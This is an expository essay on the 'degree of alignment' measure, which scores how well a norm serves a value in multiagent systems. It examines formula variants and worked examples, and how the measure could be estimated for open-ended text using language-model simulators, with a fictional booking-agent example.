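# Estimating how well a norm serves a value when the states are open-ended text

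## What the measure is and where it came from

The degree of alignment of a norm with a value is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how far a rule, once in force, moves the world towards or away from states that are better by some standard. The measure comes from research on multiagent systems, a branch of computer science that studies how independent people or programs behave in a shared environment. In this field, a norm is a rule that permits, forbids or requires actions, or changes their effects. Speed limits and income taxes are examples. A value is a standard, such as honesty or equality, by which one state of the world counts as better than another.

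Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021) set out the definition in *Value alignment*. Carles Sierra, Nardine Osman, Pablo Noriega, Jordi Sabater-Mir and Antoni Perelló-Moragues, all of the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in Bellaterra, Catalonia, had presented a first version at a workshop in 2019. The title can mislead, because "value alignment" more often means getting an AI system to act as people would want. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) reviewed 172 papers on that subject in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* and found that definitions vary widely and some papers offer none. They place the 2021 definition among the few that centre on norms.

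Montes and Sierra (2022) point out in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems* that whoever runs a platform often has no access to the inner workings of the agents that use it. The operator does set the rules, which is a practical reason to score norms rather than agents.

### States, norms and step scores

The definition starts from a labelled transition system, a standard way of describing a world that changes in steps. The system is written (S, A, T), where S is the set of states the world can be in, A is the set of actions agents can take, and T is the set of transitions. Each transition consists of a state, an action and the state that follows. A state describes the world at one moment, and it can include very little detail. In Sierra and colleagues' example, a state is the amount of money a person has. Someone with x euros who receives a salary of 2,000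 moves to a state with x + 2,000.

Suppose a government then introduces a 20% income tax. Receiving the same salary now leads to x + 1,600. The tax has changed the transition without forbidding any action or changing anyone's behaviour, and the resulting state may be one that the untaxed world did not contain. Formally, a norm is a logical formula that gives the conditions for performing an action and the results of performing it. Applying it to a world yields a "normative world", with its own transitions and possibly its own states.

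*Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2021) restates the framework more narrowly, with norms that only remove transitions from the original list. The wider version suits text better because a norm can also lead people to write something new. For example, if a forum requires reviewers to disclose their financial interests, some will write sentences they would never have written without the rule.

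A value enters as a function that compares two states:

$$\mathrm{Prf}^{\alpha}_{v}(s,s') \in [-1,1]$$

The step score measures how much agent α prefers the later state s′ to the earlier state s with respect to the value v. A positive score means that s′ is better, a negative score that it is worse, and 0 that the two are equally good. Any degree of alignment is therefore relative to an agent, since two people who both care about equality may still disagree about how much a given change advanced it.

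### From step scores to one number

A path is a sequence of transitions in which each starts where the last one ended. Sierra and colleagues define the degree of alignment of norm n with value v, for agent α, as

$$\mathrm{Algn}^{\alpha}_{n,v}=\frac{\sum_{p\in \mathit{paths}}\;\sum_{d=1}^{\mathit{length}(p)}\mathrm{Prf}^{\alpha}_{v}\big(p_I[d],\,p_F[d]\big)}{\sum_{p\in \mathit{paths}}\mathit{length}(p)}$$

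where *paths* is the set of all paths in the world with the norm in force, and p_I[d] and p_F[d] are the states before and after the d-th transition of path p. In words: take every path that can happen under the norm, score every step, add up the scores and divide by the number of steps.

Suppose a norm leaves only two possible paths. One has two steps, with scores of 0.4 and 0.2, and the other has a single step with a score of −0.3. The degree of alignment is (0.4 + 0.2 − 0.3) / 3 = 0.1. Averaging each path first and then averaging the two results would give 0. The formula gives every step the same weight, so long paths count for more than short ones.

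Nobody can list all the paths in a world of any size, and a world that contains a loop has infinitely many. Sierra and colleagues therefore suggest Monte Carlo sampling, which means drawing paths at random and averaging over the draw. They also fix the length of the paths. With x random paths of l transitions each, the sampled form is

$$\mathrm{Algn}^{\alpha}_{n,v}\approx\frac{1}{x\,l}\sum_{p\in \mathit{paths}'}\;\sum_{d=1}^{l}\mathrm{Prf}^{\alpha}_{v}\big(p_I[d],\,p_F[d]\big)$$

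where *paths′* is the sample. Since all paths now have the same length, the extra weight of long paths disappears. In the authors' own demonstration, a repeated prisoner's dilemma with taxes on the winnings, x was 20,000 and l was 10. That makes 200,000 step scores for each norm, which is no burden when a step score takes a few arithmetic operations. It would be a considerable one if every step needed a language model to write the next state and then another call to score it.

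The last definition is relative alignment, which compares two norms on the same value:

$$\mathrm{RAlgn}^{\alpha}_{n_1/n_2,v}=\mathrm{Algn}^{\alpha}_{n_1,v}-\mathrm{Algn}^{\alpha}_{n_2,v}$$

A positive result means that n₁ serves the value better than n₂. The second norm can be the absence of any rule, as with the "no taxes" arrangement in the demonstration. This is probably the most useful case, because a degree of alignment on its own mixes the norm's effect with changes that would have happened anyway. If a community is growing more honest for unrelated reasons, a rule that has no effect will still get a positive score for honesty. Subtracting the score of the same community without the rule removes that drift.

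One can average the step scores over several values, over the members of a group, or over both. The order of averaging doesn't matter with plain averages, but order can matter with other ways of combining scores.

### The authors' assumptions

Sierra and colleagues explicitly assume a consequentialist view of values, in which a value's worth shows in the outcomes of the actions it favours. Montes and Sierra, in their 2022 paper, contrast this choice with work by Serramià and colleagues, in which a function specifies from the outset how strongly each norm supports each value, and an algorithm then picks the best set of norms. The consequentialist approach needs transitions, and eventually simulators, because it requires working out what a norm leads to, which the other approach does not. The resulting score leaves out anything in a norm's favour apart from its effects, such as the conviction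 that a duty to tell the truth is right whatever the consequences.

They also assume a fixed ontology, meaning that the kinds of things and properties a state can include are settled beforehand. At every moment there is one explicit state, the same for all agents, and it changes only through admissible events and rule-compliant actions. Taken literally, this excludes rule-breaking. It also fits conversation badly, because people in a conversation know different things, bring up subjects that no designer listed, and ignore rules they dislike.

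The measure also assumes that all transitions are equally likely. The paper acknowledges that this is false in reality, since norms make some states easier to reach than others and people do not choose their actions evenly. It keeps the assumption for simplicity and suggests giving less weight to improbable paths where the probabilities are available. Equal likelihood is a crude but workable starting point in a game with two moves per player, but it is unworkable for text because nearly every possible string of words is gibberish, which would dominate the average. Anyone who wants to use the measure on text therefore needs a behaviour policy from the start, meaning a rule or model that gives the probability of each actor taking each action.

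The largest gap concerns the step score itself. Sierra and colleagues tie each value v to a set of relevant state properties, Φ_v. For equality between men and women, the properties might include equal salaries and equal parental leave, whereas it is irrelevant whether engineers earn between 40,000 and 50,000 euros. The step score is then some function f of two quantities:

$$\mathrm{Prf}_{v}(s,s') = f\big(P(s\models\Phi_v),\;P(s'\models\Phi_v)\big)$$

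Here P(s ⊨ Φ_v) is the probability that, or the degree to which, the properties hold in state s. The paper defines neither P nor f in general and leaves both to future work. This matters little when states are bank balances, because a reasonable formula is easy to write for each case. When a state is forty messages between strangers, finding P and f is a large part of the work.

### What a formal world supplies

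The toy society in Montes and Sierra's 2022 paper shows how much a formal world contains before anyone computes anything. It has 200 agents. A state consists of each agent's wealth and the fifth of the wealth ranking to which the agent belongs, and those variables specify the state completely. Four norms govern taxation, redistribution, the detection of tax evaders and their fines. Given a state and the settings of the norms, a program calculates the next state, with chance deciding only which evaders get caught. For equality, the score of a state is 1 minus twice the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality. (The two authors score the last state of each path and not the steps, a variant that does not affect the point here.)

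The designer stipulates the list of possible states, the transition rule and the scoring function, and so cannot be wrong about them. The resulting number may have sampling error, but there is no further question of whether the toy society "really" behaves that way. Montes and Sierra say explicitly that their approach cannot handle a value until somebody has turned it into a scoring function.

The measure needs a list of possible states, a rule that gives the next state, and a formula that scores the change in a value. Open-ended text provides none of these. Suppose a forum requires reviewers to disclose their financial interests, and its owners want to know how well this requirement serves honesty. The natural choice of state is the discussion so far, but no list of possible discussions exists. There is also no rule that gives the next post. A reviewer might disclose a payment, stop posting,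 or find a wording that is true but misleading, and nothing in the forum's software determines which. Finally, no formula like the Gini index turns two versions of a thread into a number for the gain in honesty.

A language model can produce something for each of these gaps by writing a plausible next post and, when asked, rating the change. The rest of this inquiry examines whether the average of such ratings estimates the quantity that Sierra and colleagues defined or only resembles it.

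### Attempts with language models

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a computation of this measure in which a language model supplies the transitions. Eleven searches of arXiv and the wider web found none. The searches were not exhaustive and did not cover research that uses language models to generate norms or write policy scenarios, so an example may exist there.

*Value-Aware Multiagent Systems* (Osman, 2025) surveys the work that grew out of the definition. It covers programs that search for well-aligned norms, agents that assess norms from one another's point of view, a simulation of anti-poverty policy, and decision models for medical protocols developed with a Barcelona hospital, but no language-model simulators. *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) lists metrics for the degree to which norms promote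 or demote values among the things the field lacks, although the first version of such a metric appeared seven years earlier. The paper is about systems with real people in them, which somebody has to monitor as they run, and a formula that requires a complete list of states is not much help there.

Searches for this measure can turn up different measures with similar names. For example, the 2026 paper *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* reports an "alignment rate", which measures agreement between a model's stated values and the values shown in the dialogue it writes, without reference to any norm.

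The nearest relative is an experiment by Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*. They wrote norms in ordinary English, as short "constitutions", and gave them to six agents, all run by the language model GPT-OSS-120B. The agents lived on a six-by-six grid for 40 turns, gathering materials for two team projects, while an overseer removed the lowest contributor every ten turns. Each run received a stability score of 0.5 times productivity plus 0.3 times the survival rate minus 0.2 times the frequency of conflict, with a floor at zero. The merit of a constitution was its expected score, which the researchers estimated from two runs per candidate during an automated search for better rules and from ten runs for the final figures. Instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest averaged 0.249. Rules that the model Claude 4.5 Opus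 had designed for the purpose reached 0.332, and the rules that came out of the search reached 0.556. (Two of the winner's ten runs came from the search that selected it, which may flatter it slightly.)

This earlier work already contains much of the idea. It states norms in natural language, uses a language model as the behaviour policy instead of treating all actions as equally likely, and averages over sampled runs. But ordinary code moves the agents and counts the wood and stone, so the transitions are as certain as in a formal world. Its score also covers a whole run and combines three aims, whereas the measure of Sierra and colleagues scores single steps for a single value.

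*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026), a follow-up, shows how much the score depends on those certain transitions. It used the same kind of score in three coded environments over 180 runs. One was a public goods game, in which players put tokens into a common pool and the program multiplies the pool by a fixed factor and shares it out. With a factor of 1.5, the automated search produced rules requiring agents to contribute everything and to punish those who did not. These rules scored 0.470, against 0.332 for agents without any rules. The researchers then cut the factor to 0.75, so that contributing destroyed wealth, and kept the same rules. The rules now scored 0.477, but the agents without rules scored 0.513. Changing one number in the transition rule had moved the difference between norm and baseline from +0.138 to −0.036. A language model that misjudged an incentive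 of that sort could get the sign of a relative alignment wrong even if every path it wrote looked sensible.

Predicted transitions do appear in research on agents that carry out tasks. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), an agent plays ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form. The agent samples four candidate actions, a world model predicts the state that would follow each, and a critic, a component trained to value states, picks the most promising. This is close to what a text version of the measure would need, which is a predicted next state and a number for it. But the number here is the chance of eventually completing the task, which can be checked against the outcome of every episode. Honesty and equality have no such outcome to train a critic on. Because ALFWorld is a program, the researchers could also replace the predicted next state with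 the true one and compare the results, which is not possible with a real forum.

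## Choosing which version of the formula to estimate

Later papers that build on Sierra and colleagues' definition keep the name "degree of alignment" but change what the formula averages. These changes can reverse the ranking of two norms, even though they look minor. The choice of formula therefore comes before any work on simulators.

### Pooled steps, path averages and end states

The original formula, with its single average over all steps, can be called the pooled version. Barez and Torr (2023), in *Measuring Value Alignment*, restate the framework for Markov decision processes, a standard model of step-by-step choice in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action. They average within each path first, and then across paths:

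$$D_{n,v}=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\;\frac{1}{|p|}\sum_{d=1}^{|p|}\mathrm{Prf}_{v}\big(p_I[d],\,p_F[d]\big)$$

In this path-average version of the formula, P is the set of paths under the norm and |p| is the number of steps in path p.

Long paths weigh more in the pooled version, so it can rank norms differently from the path-average version when path lengths vary. Suppose a norm allows two paths, one with a single step that scores +1 and one with nine steps that each score 0. The pooled version gives 1/10 = 0.1, and the path-average version gives (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. If every step under a second norm scores 0.2, both versions give that norm 0.2, so it ranks above the first norm in the pooled version but below it in the path-average version.

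Both answers are valid. On a forum with many two-post exchanges and a few hundred-post quarrels, the pooled version mostly measures the quarrels, and the path-average version mostly measures the short exchanges. Barez and Torr don't discuss the difference, and their verbal description of their result, as the average change across all transitions in all paths, fits the pooled formula better than their own.

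The end-state version drops the steps altogether. It first appears in Montes and Sierra (2021), in *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, and the 2022 paper by Montes and Sierra writes it as

$$\mathrm{Algn}_{N,v}=\mathbb{E}\big[f_v(\mathrm{out}(P_N))\big]$$

where N is a set of norms, P_N is a random path under those norms, out(·) picks the last state of the path, and f_v scores a single state between −1 and 1. The 2021 paper openly presents this as a departure from the original. Its reasoning is that a policy-maker has targets for where society should end up and cares less about the route. The same paper also hands the scoring to an outside examiner, such as a tax authority, and not to the individual agents, and Montes and Sierra consider this the more significant departure of the two. Anyone who uses a language model as the judge of a conversation makes the same move.

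### A worked example that is hard to reproduce

Barez and Torr illustrate their version with a self-driving car that can be in one of three states: safe, unsafe or accident. Driving fast takes the car from safe to unsafe with probability 0.8, and from unsafe to accident with probability 0.6. For the value of safety, the first step scores −0.2 and the second −0.4. They give the norm "always drive slow" a degree of alignment of 0 because the car stays safe, although they print the probability of staying safe as 0.9 and don't explain the other 0.1. They give the norm "drive fast when safe" a degree of "around −0.22", averaged over four possible paths.

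The paper prints only one of the four paths, from safe to unsafe to accident, which averages −0.3. One natural guess is that every path starts in the safe state and has two steps, and that the car keeps driving fast and stays in its current state when a transition doesn't happen. These assumptions produce exactly four paths, with averages of 0, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.3. Their mean is −0.125, or −0.192 if weighted by the printed probabilities.

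Averaging over paths of different lengths comes closer to the published figure. A step that stays safe, a step from safe to unsafe, a step from unsafe to accident, and the full two-step crash have averages of 0, −0.2, −0.4 and −0.3, and the mean of those is −0.225. This may be how the paper got its figure, but nothing in it singles out these four paths. The pooled version gives −0.24 for the same set. Slow driving scores higher than fast driving on every reading, so the ranking holds, but the number depends on a list of paths that a reader has to guess.

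In their section on preferences, Barez and Torr write that a positive score favours the first of the two states, which reverses the sign convention of Sierra and colleagues. Under that reading, going from safe to unsafe would score +0.2, and fast driving would be rated the safer norm. Their sentence is probably a slip, because the car example follows the original convention. Copying it into the instructions for a judge would reverse the sign of every result.

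### Why the middle of a path can cancel

The simplest way to get a step score is to score both states and subtract:

$$\mathrm{Prf}_v(s,s')=f_v(s')-f_v(s)$$

(For the result to stay between −1 and 1, f_v has to run over a range no wider than 1, for example from 0 to 1.) Adding up these scores along a path with states s₀, s₁, …, s_L gives

$$\big(f_v(s_1)-f_v(s_0)\big)+\big(f_v(s_2)-f_v(s_1)\big)+\dots+\big(f_v(s_L)-f_v(s_{L-1})\big)=f_v(s_L)-f_v(s_0)$$

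With this kind of score, the step version is a telescoping sum. Each intermediate state's score is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out. The total therefore depends only on the first and last states, even though the formula includes every step. For example, the total is 0 both for a thread in which honesty stays at 0.8 throughout and for one in which it falls from 0.8 to 0.1 and then returns to 0.8.

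If every path has l steps, the average becomes

$$\mathrm{Algn}_{n,v}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[f_v(s_l)]-\mathbb{E}[f_v(s_0)]}{l}$$

If the norms being compared share their starting states, this equals the end-state version minus a constant, divided by another constant. The pooled, path-average and end-state versions then rank all norms identically, so collecting ten judgements per path instead of one adds no information about the ranking.

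When paths differ in length, the versions again give different results. The pooled version divides the mean net change by the mean length. The path-average version divides each path's net change by its length and then averages the results. Both can mislead when the norm affects how long a conversation lasts. Suppose that arguments on a forum lower civility by 0.4 whether or not a rule is in force, but the rule ends them after four posts instead of ten. The score is −0.04 without the rule and −0.1 with it. The rule looks harmful, even though it leaves the forum in an equally good state and spares everyone six posts. A simple remedy is to treat a finished conversation as staying in its last state, with step scores of 0, until it reaches the common length.

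Some step scores don't telescope. One of the other readings of equality in Sierra and colleagues' demonstration divides each gain by the player's new total, and actually tracks only personal gain. Winning 3 and then 9 scores 1 + 0.75, while winning 9 and then 3 scores 1 + 0.25, although both players end with 12. A language model's scores probably won't telescope either if it rates each change separately, because its ratings can be inconsistent. It might give +0.5 when a reviewer adds a disclosure and −0.3 when the reviewer deletes it, so a thread back in its original state would appear to have gained 0.2 in honesty. Loops like this are an easy test, because the correct total is 0 for any value that depends only on the state.

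### The prisoner's dilemma without sampling

The demonstration in Sierra and colleagues' paper is small enough to calculate exactly. Two players, alpha and beta, repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate they get 6 each, and if both defect they get 3 each. A lone defector gets 9 and the other player gets nothing. The state is the pair of accumulated winnings (x, y). There are three norms: no tax, an incremental tax that takes 3 from a win of 6 and 5 from a win of 9, and a fixed tax of one third on everything. The first reading of equality scores a step by the fall in relative inequality:

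$$\mathrm{Prf}(s,s')=\frac{|x-y|}{\max\{x,y\}}-\frac{|x'-y'|}{\max\{x',y'\}}$$

This is a difference of state scores, so it telescopes, and only the starting and final inequality matter. Montes and Sierra, who reuse the game in their paper on equilibria, start both players at zero. The formula then gives 0/0 for the starting inequality, and the sensible convention is to set it to 0.

Suppose alpha always cooperates and beta tosses a fair coin in each of ten rounds, defecting k times. Without tax, alpha collects 6 in each of the other 10 − k rounds, for a total of 60 − 6k. Beta collects the same plus 9 for each defection, for a total of 60 + 3k. The gap is 9k, and dividing by beta's total gives 9k/(60 + 3k) = 3k/(20 + k). The same calculation applies to the taxed games, with smaller payoffs.

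| | No tax | Incremental tax | Fixed tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha's total | 60 − 6k | 30 − 3k | 40 − 4k |
| Beta's total | 60 + 3k | 30 + k | 40 + 2k |
| Final inequality | 3k/(20 + k) | 4k/(30 + k) | 3k/(20 + k) |
| Mean final inequality | 0.590 | 0.564 | 0.590 |
| Degree of alignment | −0.0590 | −0.0564 | −0.0590 |

The means weight each k by its probability, which is the number of ways to choose k rounds out of ten, divided by 1,024. The last row is the negative of the mean final inequality, divided by the ten steps.

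The relative alignment of the incremental tax against no tax is about +0.0026. The fixed tax scores exactly the same as no tax because it multiplies every payoff by two thirds, which leaves the ratio of the gap to the larger total unchanged. The incremental tax helps because it reduces the reward for exploiting a cooperator from 1.5 to 1.33 times the cooperative payoff. Sierra and colleagues published the same ranking for this case, with the incremental tax first and the other two tied.

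All the scores are negative because the game starts from perfect equality, which can only fall. The norm "best aligned" with equality is therefore the one that reduces it least. The scores also differ very little on a scale from −1 to 1, partly because the formula divides a single net change by the number of steps.

The exact results also differ from the published table when both players choose at random. Sierra and colleagues report no preferred norm in this case on any reading of equality, and explain that random play leads to an egalitarian society. But on the first reading, the exact scores are about −0.0279 without tax and −0.0234 with the incremental tax. The difference of +0.0045 is larger than the one they reported for a cooperating alpha, and much larger than the sampling error of 20,000 paths.

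Random play is egalitarian on average, but someone finishes ahead in most individual games, and the score counts the gap regardless of who leads. For any given sequence of moves, the incremental tax produces less final inequality than no tax, unless the players finish level or every round had a lone defector. Direct calculation therefore doesn't support the paper's ranking, and the source of the discrepancy is unclear because the paper prints only rankings, not scores. This is a useful warning that a plausible explanation can accompany an unsupported ranking, even when each player has only two moves to choose from.

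### Change, level and the need for a baseline

The step version scores a norm by the change in the value. If a disclosure rule keeps honesty at 0.9 in one forum, and a ban on criticising reviewers keeps it at 0.1 in another, both norms score 0. Many good rules exist to stop things getting worse, and the step version doesn't count that benefit.

Comparing each norm with a baseline distinguishes the two norms that looked identical. Suppose that without the disclosure rule, honesty would have fallen from 0.9 to 0.4 over ten steps, a score of −0.05 per step. The rule's relative alignment is then +0.05. If honesty would have risen from 0.1 to 0.6 without the ban on criticism, the ban's relative alignment is −0.05.

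The end-state version scores how good the final state is, so it needs a baseline to separate a norm's effect from how good the world already was. In the tax society in Montes and Sierra's 2022 paper, the best norms for equality score 0.95 and the best norms for fairness (which there means that tax evaders end up in the poorest fifth) score 0.93. The baselines are 0.34 for equality and −0.59 for fairness, so the gains are 0.61 and 1.52. The norms for fairness produced a gain about two and a half times as large, even though the final scores are nearly equal.

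Wealth starts out spread evenly between 0 and 100, which gives a Gini index of one third and a baseline score of about 0.33. About a fifth of the evaders start in the poorest fifth, which gives a baseline score of −0.6.

Montes and Sierra use a frozen world as their baseline, in which no taxes or payments move any money and the last state of every path equals the first. They introduced it in 2021 as a lack of regulation and described it in 2022 as a lack of evolution. These are equivalent in their toy society but not on a forum, where people keep posting even when there are no rules. Subtracting the frozen baseline from an end-state score gives the total change since the start, which a telescoping step score already contains. Isolating the norm's contribution requires running the world without the norm as well. For text, this means simulating a second set of conversations, whereas the frozen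 baseline needs only the opening posts.

The two sets must also begin from the same states. Say that a researcher tests norm A on threads that start at 0.2 for honesty and end at 0.6, and norm B on threads that start at 0.8 and end at 0.9. Over ten steps, the step version favours A, by 0.04 to 0.01. The end-state version favours B, by 0.9 to 0.6. Neither comparison says which rule works better, because the threads in B had little room to improve and the threads in A had a lot. With a common set of starting states and a common length, the starting term cancels from the relative alignment:

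$$\mathrm{RAlgn}_{n_1/n_2,v}=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{n_1}[f_v(s_l)]-\mathbb{E}_{n_2}[f_v(s_l)]}{l}$$

A few papers score levels along the whole path instead of at the end. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, Montes and Sierra keep the pooled formula but score each step as 1 minus four times the Gini index of the later state. Because the game starts from perfect equality, they considered it more useful to track the disparity that develops than to compare consecutive states. Two players who stay perfectly equal get +1 under this score, whereas a difference score would give them 0.

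*Algorithms for learning value-aligned policies considering admissibility relaxation* (Holgado-Sánchez, Arias and colleagues, 2024) averages the state scores of a path, partly so that the path's length doesn't matter. A later variant in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) adds up a reward for each state and action, which makes length matter again.

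The 2024 paper also warns against relying on averages alone. In its example, a tanker carries water to four villages during a drought, and equity is measured by the Gini index of water per person. A route can have an excellent average and still leave one village, at some point, without enough water for basic needs. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore add a floor that every state on the route should stay above. A forum has the same problem if one thread in the middle of the month contains a credible threat and everything is pleasant again by the end.

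### Which version for which question

For most questions about a rule on text, the best default is the end-state version, computed as a relative alignment with the no-rule world as the baseline and the same opening texts for both. It estimates what a forum owner usually wants to know, which is whether the forum will be better off with the rule than without it. It also needs the fewest judgements. With the sample size that Montes and Sierra used, 500 paths of ten transitions, it takes 500 judgements per norm, whereas step scores take 5,000.

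Step scores are worth the extra work when the value concerns the moves themselves, as with courtesy or keeping promises, and the judge scores something other than the difference between two states. How to average them depends on the unit of interest. The pooled version suits a moderator who has to read every post. A company that wants to know how a typical customer's conversation goes is better served by the path-average version, because a few very long conversations would dominate the pooled result. If paths vary in length, it is sensible to calculate both, which requires no further scoring once the step scores exist. A large gap between them means the norm affects long and short conversations differently.

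When a single bad moment is unacceptable, as with a threat or a leaked medical record, the quantity to estimate is the lowest state score on each path, or the share of paths that ever fall below a minimum score, again with and without the norm. The end state's score or a mean is not enough, because either can be acceptable even when one moment was not.

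## Putting states, norms and actors into text

A fictional travel company uses a language model as its booking agent. The agent chats with customers, searches a table of fares and takes payment. The company wants to know how well a new rule, "before taking payment, mention any cheaper fare that meets the request," would serve honesty. The baseline is the same agent without the rule. In a typical conversation, a customer asks for a return flight from Dublin to Lisbon with one suitcase. The agent offers a fare of €240, although a fare of €180 also meets the request. All the fares, percentages and scores in this example are also fictional.

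### What to write down as the state

The obvious choice of state is the whole transcript. Its main drawback is length, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. *Neuro-Symbolic Synergy for World Modeling* (2026) uses a common workaround, which is to keep a description of the task and as much of the recent history as fits. In a long booking conversation, one of the first details lost could be the suitcase that the customer mentioned in their first message. A €150 fare that includes only hand luggage would then seem to meet the request.

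A structured record is much shorter, with fields for the route, the dates, the luggage, the fares mentioned so far and whether the customer has paid. Babayev, Sinitsa and colleagues (*SerenAI*, 2026) trained a model to produce records with four fields: what changed, the resulting state, whether the step was valid and whether the process is over. Code can check such a record automatically. After training, the model's resulting state matched the reference exactly in 42% of test cases. Babayev and colleagues acknowledge that exact matching can undervalue a state that means the same as the reference but is worded differently. Giving fields like dates a fixed format helps with this.

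A record omits any information it has no field for. If the agent writes "there is a €180 fare, but I wouldn't trust that airline", the record shows only that the agent mentioned the fare. This is a serious loss when the value is honesty, because people often mislead through wording and emphasis.

Adding a short written summary to the record can preserve some of the tone, but its writer may leave things out. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning*, point out that a model can lose facts when it first writes a state and each time it rewrites it. They have the model output only the changes, which ordinary code then applies to the old state. Compared with rewriting the whole state, this raised the score for correctly predicted facts from 0.499 to 0.556 with a small model, Qwen3-4B, and from 0.597 to 0.625 with GPT-5.2. The comparison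 used 500 examples from ScienceWorld, a text environment built around school science tasks.

Results in the same paper suggest that compression is worthwhile for predicting further ahead. Models that predicted directly from the history scored 97.0 out of 100 for facts one step ahead and 79.6 for facts ten steps ahead. Models that predicted from a compressed text state scored 91.5 and 87.8. The two kinds of model were also trained differently, which may explain part of the difference. For a short conversation, the transcript is probably the better choice.

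There is a formal test of whether a compressed state is good enough. Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Belief States for World Models*, call a text state sufficient if it predicts the next observation as well as the full history does:

$$\Pr(\text{next observation}\mid\text{history, action})=\Pr(\text{next observation}\mid\text{text state, action})$$

The next observation is what the environment shows in response to the action. If a model predicts it from both the history and the summary, accurate predictions are no evidence that the summary is good, since the model could ignore it. Errors reveal facts missing from the summary only if the model has to work from the summary alone. In two text environments, training under that restriction improved the quality of the states by up to 57%, while one-step predictions stayed about as accurate. In the booking example, if the judge (the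 model that scores honesty) reads a summary while the simulator reads the transcript, accurate simulation is no reason to trust the summary.

A state can be sufficient for prediction but still not for scoring a value. Suppose the agent falsely claims that €240 is the lowest fare, and the customer pays and never finds out. The lie has no effect on anything that happens later. Wang and colleagues allow two histories to share a state when they lead to the same observable future, so a state could meet their criterion and still omit the lie. A state for measuring honesty has to keep whatever the honesty score depends on, even if it no longer affects what happens next.

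### Facts that are not in the text

Even the complete transcript shows only part of the situation. The sentence "€240 is the cheapest I can find" might be true in one conversation and false in another with an identical transcript, depending on the fare table, which the customer never sees. Other hidden facts include the customer's budget and the commission the company earns on each fare.

Barez and Torr suggest extending their framework to partially observed worlds, in which the actors see only part of the state, but don't work this out. Text games already have this structure, because a program holds the full state and shows the player only part of it. In a booking simulation, the program can likewise keep the fare table, while the agent sees its search results, the customer sees the messages, and the judge sees everything.

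Even the designer does not know some facts, such as why a customer is hesitating. According to *Agent-BRACE* (2026), several existing methods that summarise a situation in text keep only the most likely explanation. *Agent-BRACE* instead attaches a verbal estimate of likelihood to each claim, so a summary might describe a customer as "probably travelling for work". A simpler option when sampling paths is to draw the hidden fact at random at the start and keep it fixed until the conversation ends. One simulated customer might then be short of money and another in a hurry, so the uncertainty appears as variation between paths.

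Most bookings take only a few messages, so the best state here is the whole transcript plus a record of the fares, the booking and the payment, which code keeps up to date. A summary is worth its risks only when the transcript is too long for the model.

### Three ways to impose the rule

Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2018), in *Reasoning about Norms Revision*, write a norm as a condition, an obligation or prohibition, a deadline and a sanction. The booking rule fits this format well:

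$$(\textit{cheaper fare meets the request},\;\; O(\textit{mention it}),\;\; \textit{payment},\;\; \textit{penalty})$$

The O marks an obligation. Writing the rule like this exposes questions that the English sentence leaves open, such as whether a 5 a.m. departure meets the request if the customer didn't give a time. The designer has to settle these questions before running anything, because otherwise the agent and the judge may answer them differently.

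The strictest way to impose a norm is regimentation, which makes violations impossible. In *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre define it as deleting the transitions that lead to a violation. In the booking example, software could block payment until the record shows that the agent mentioned the cheaper fare.

Deleting transitions works for payments, which are software commands, but nobody can list every sentence that breaks a rule about wording. Grossi and colleagues describe a variant that suits text better, in which an action is allowed to happen and then undone if its result is unacceptable. In their example, throwing a six is forbidden. Without the option to undo a throw, the only way to guarantee compliance is to ban dice. For text, the agent drafts a message, and any draft that breaks the rule is discarded.

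Regimentation has limits. Grossi and colleagues cite the duty to return a library book within two weeks as an example of a norm that nobody can regiment. *Governing Governance* (2017) adds that regimentation leaves no room for justified exceptions, such as speeding in an emergency. Under regimentation, a customer who has already seen and rejected the €180 fare would have to hear about it again.

The second method is to put the rule in the agent's instructions and leave the agent free to break it. The instructions have to include the rule in every simulated conversation, because a fact in a prompt affects a language model only during the current session (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025, *Contemporary Agent Technology*).

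The third method adds detection and penalties. Grossi and colleagues distinguish even perfect enforcement from regimentation, because it makes violations irrational but still possible. If other agents do the enforcing, they need a reason to do it, which may require further norms. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2016) studies a system in which agents monitor one another and earn tokens for catching violations. It proves that when agents are strategic, no equilibrium has perfect enforcement, although a designer can make violations as rare as desired.

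Penalties in a simulation don't necessarily deter anyone. In the tax society that Montes and Sierra built, 10 of the 200 agents try to evade tax at every step, however high the fine or the chance of being caught. A higher fine only takes more money from them. This simplification was deliberate, but it wouldn't work in a study of how people respond to fines. A penalty can influence a language model's next message only through the text the model reads, so the simulation has to report penalties to the agent. *Institutional AI* (2026) does this in an experiment on collusion in simulated markets. It compares agents that have no rule, agents whose prompt contains a written prohibition, and agents that also receive a notice each round about their status and possible penalties. This comparison makes it possible to separate the effect of the written prohibition from the effect of enforcement.

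The three methods can produce quite different scores. Suppose that a final state scores 0.9 for honesty if the agent mentioned the cheaper fare plainly, 0.5 if it mentioned the fare in a slanted way (as with the airline it "wouldn't trust"), and 0.2 if it never mentioned it. For conversations in which a cheaper fare exists, the results might be:

| | Plain mention | Slanted mention | No mention | Mean honesty | Relative alignment |
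|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 30% | 0% | 70% | 0.41 | |
| Payment blocked until the agent mentions the fare | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0.78 | +0.37 |
| Rule in the instructions | 60% | 10% | 30% | 0.65 | +0.24 |
| Rule with detection and penalties | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0.67 | +0.26 |

In these invented figures, penalties cut violations from 30% to 10% but raise honesty by only 0.02, because the agent often complies in a slanted way.

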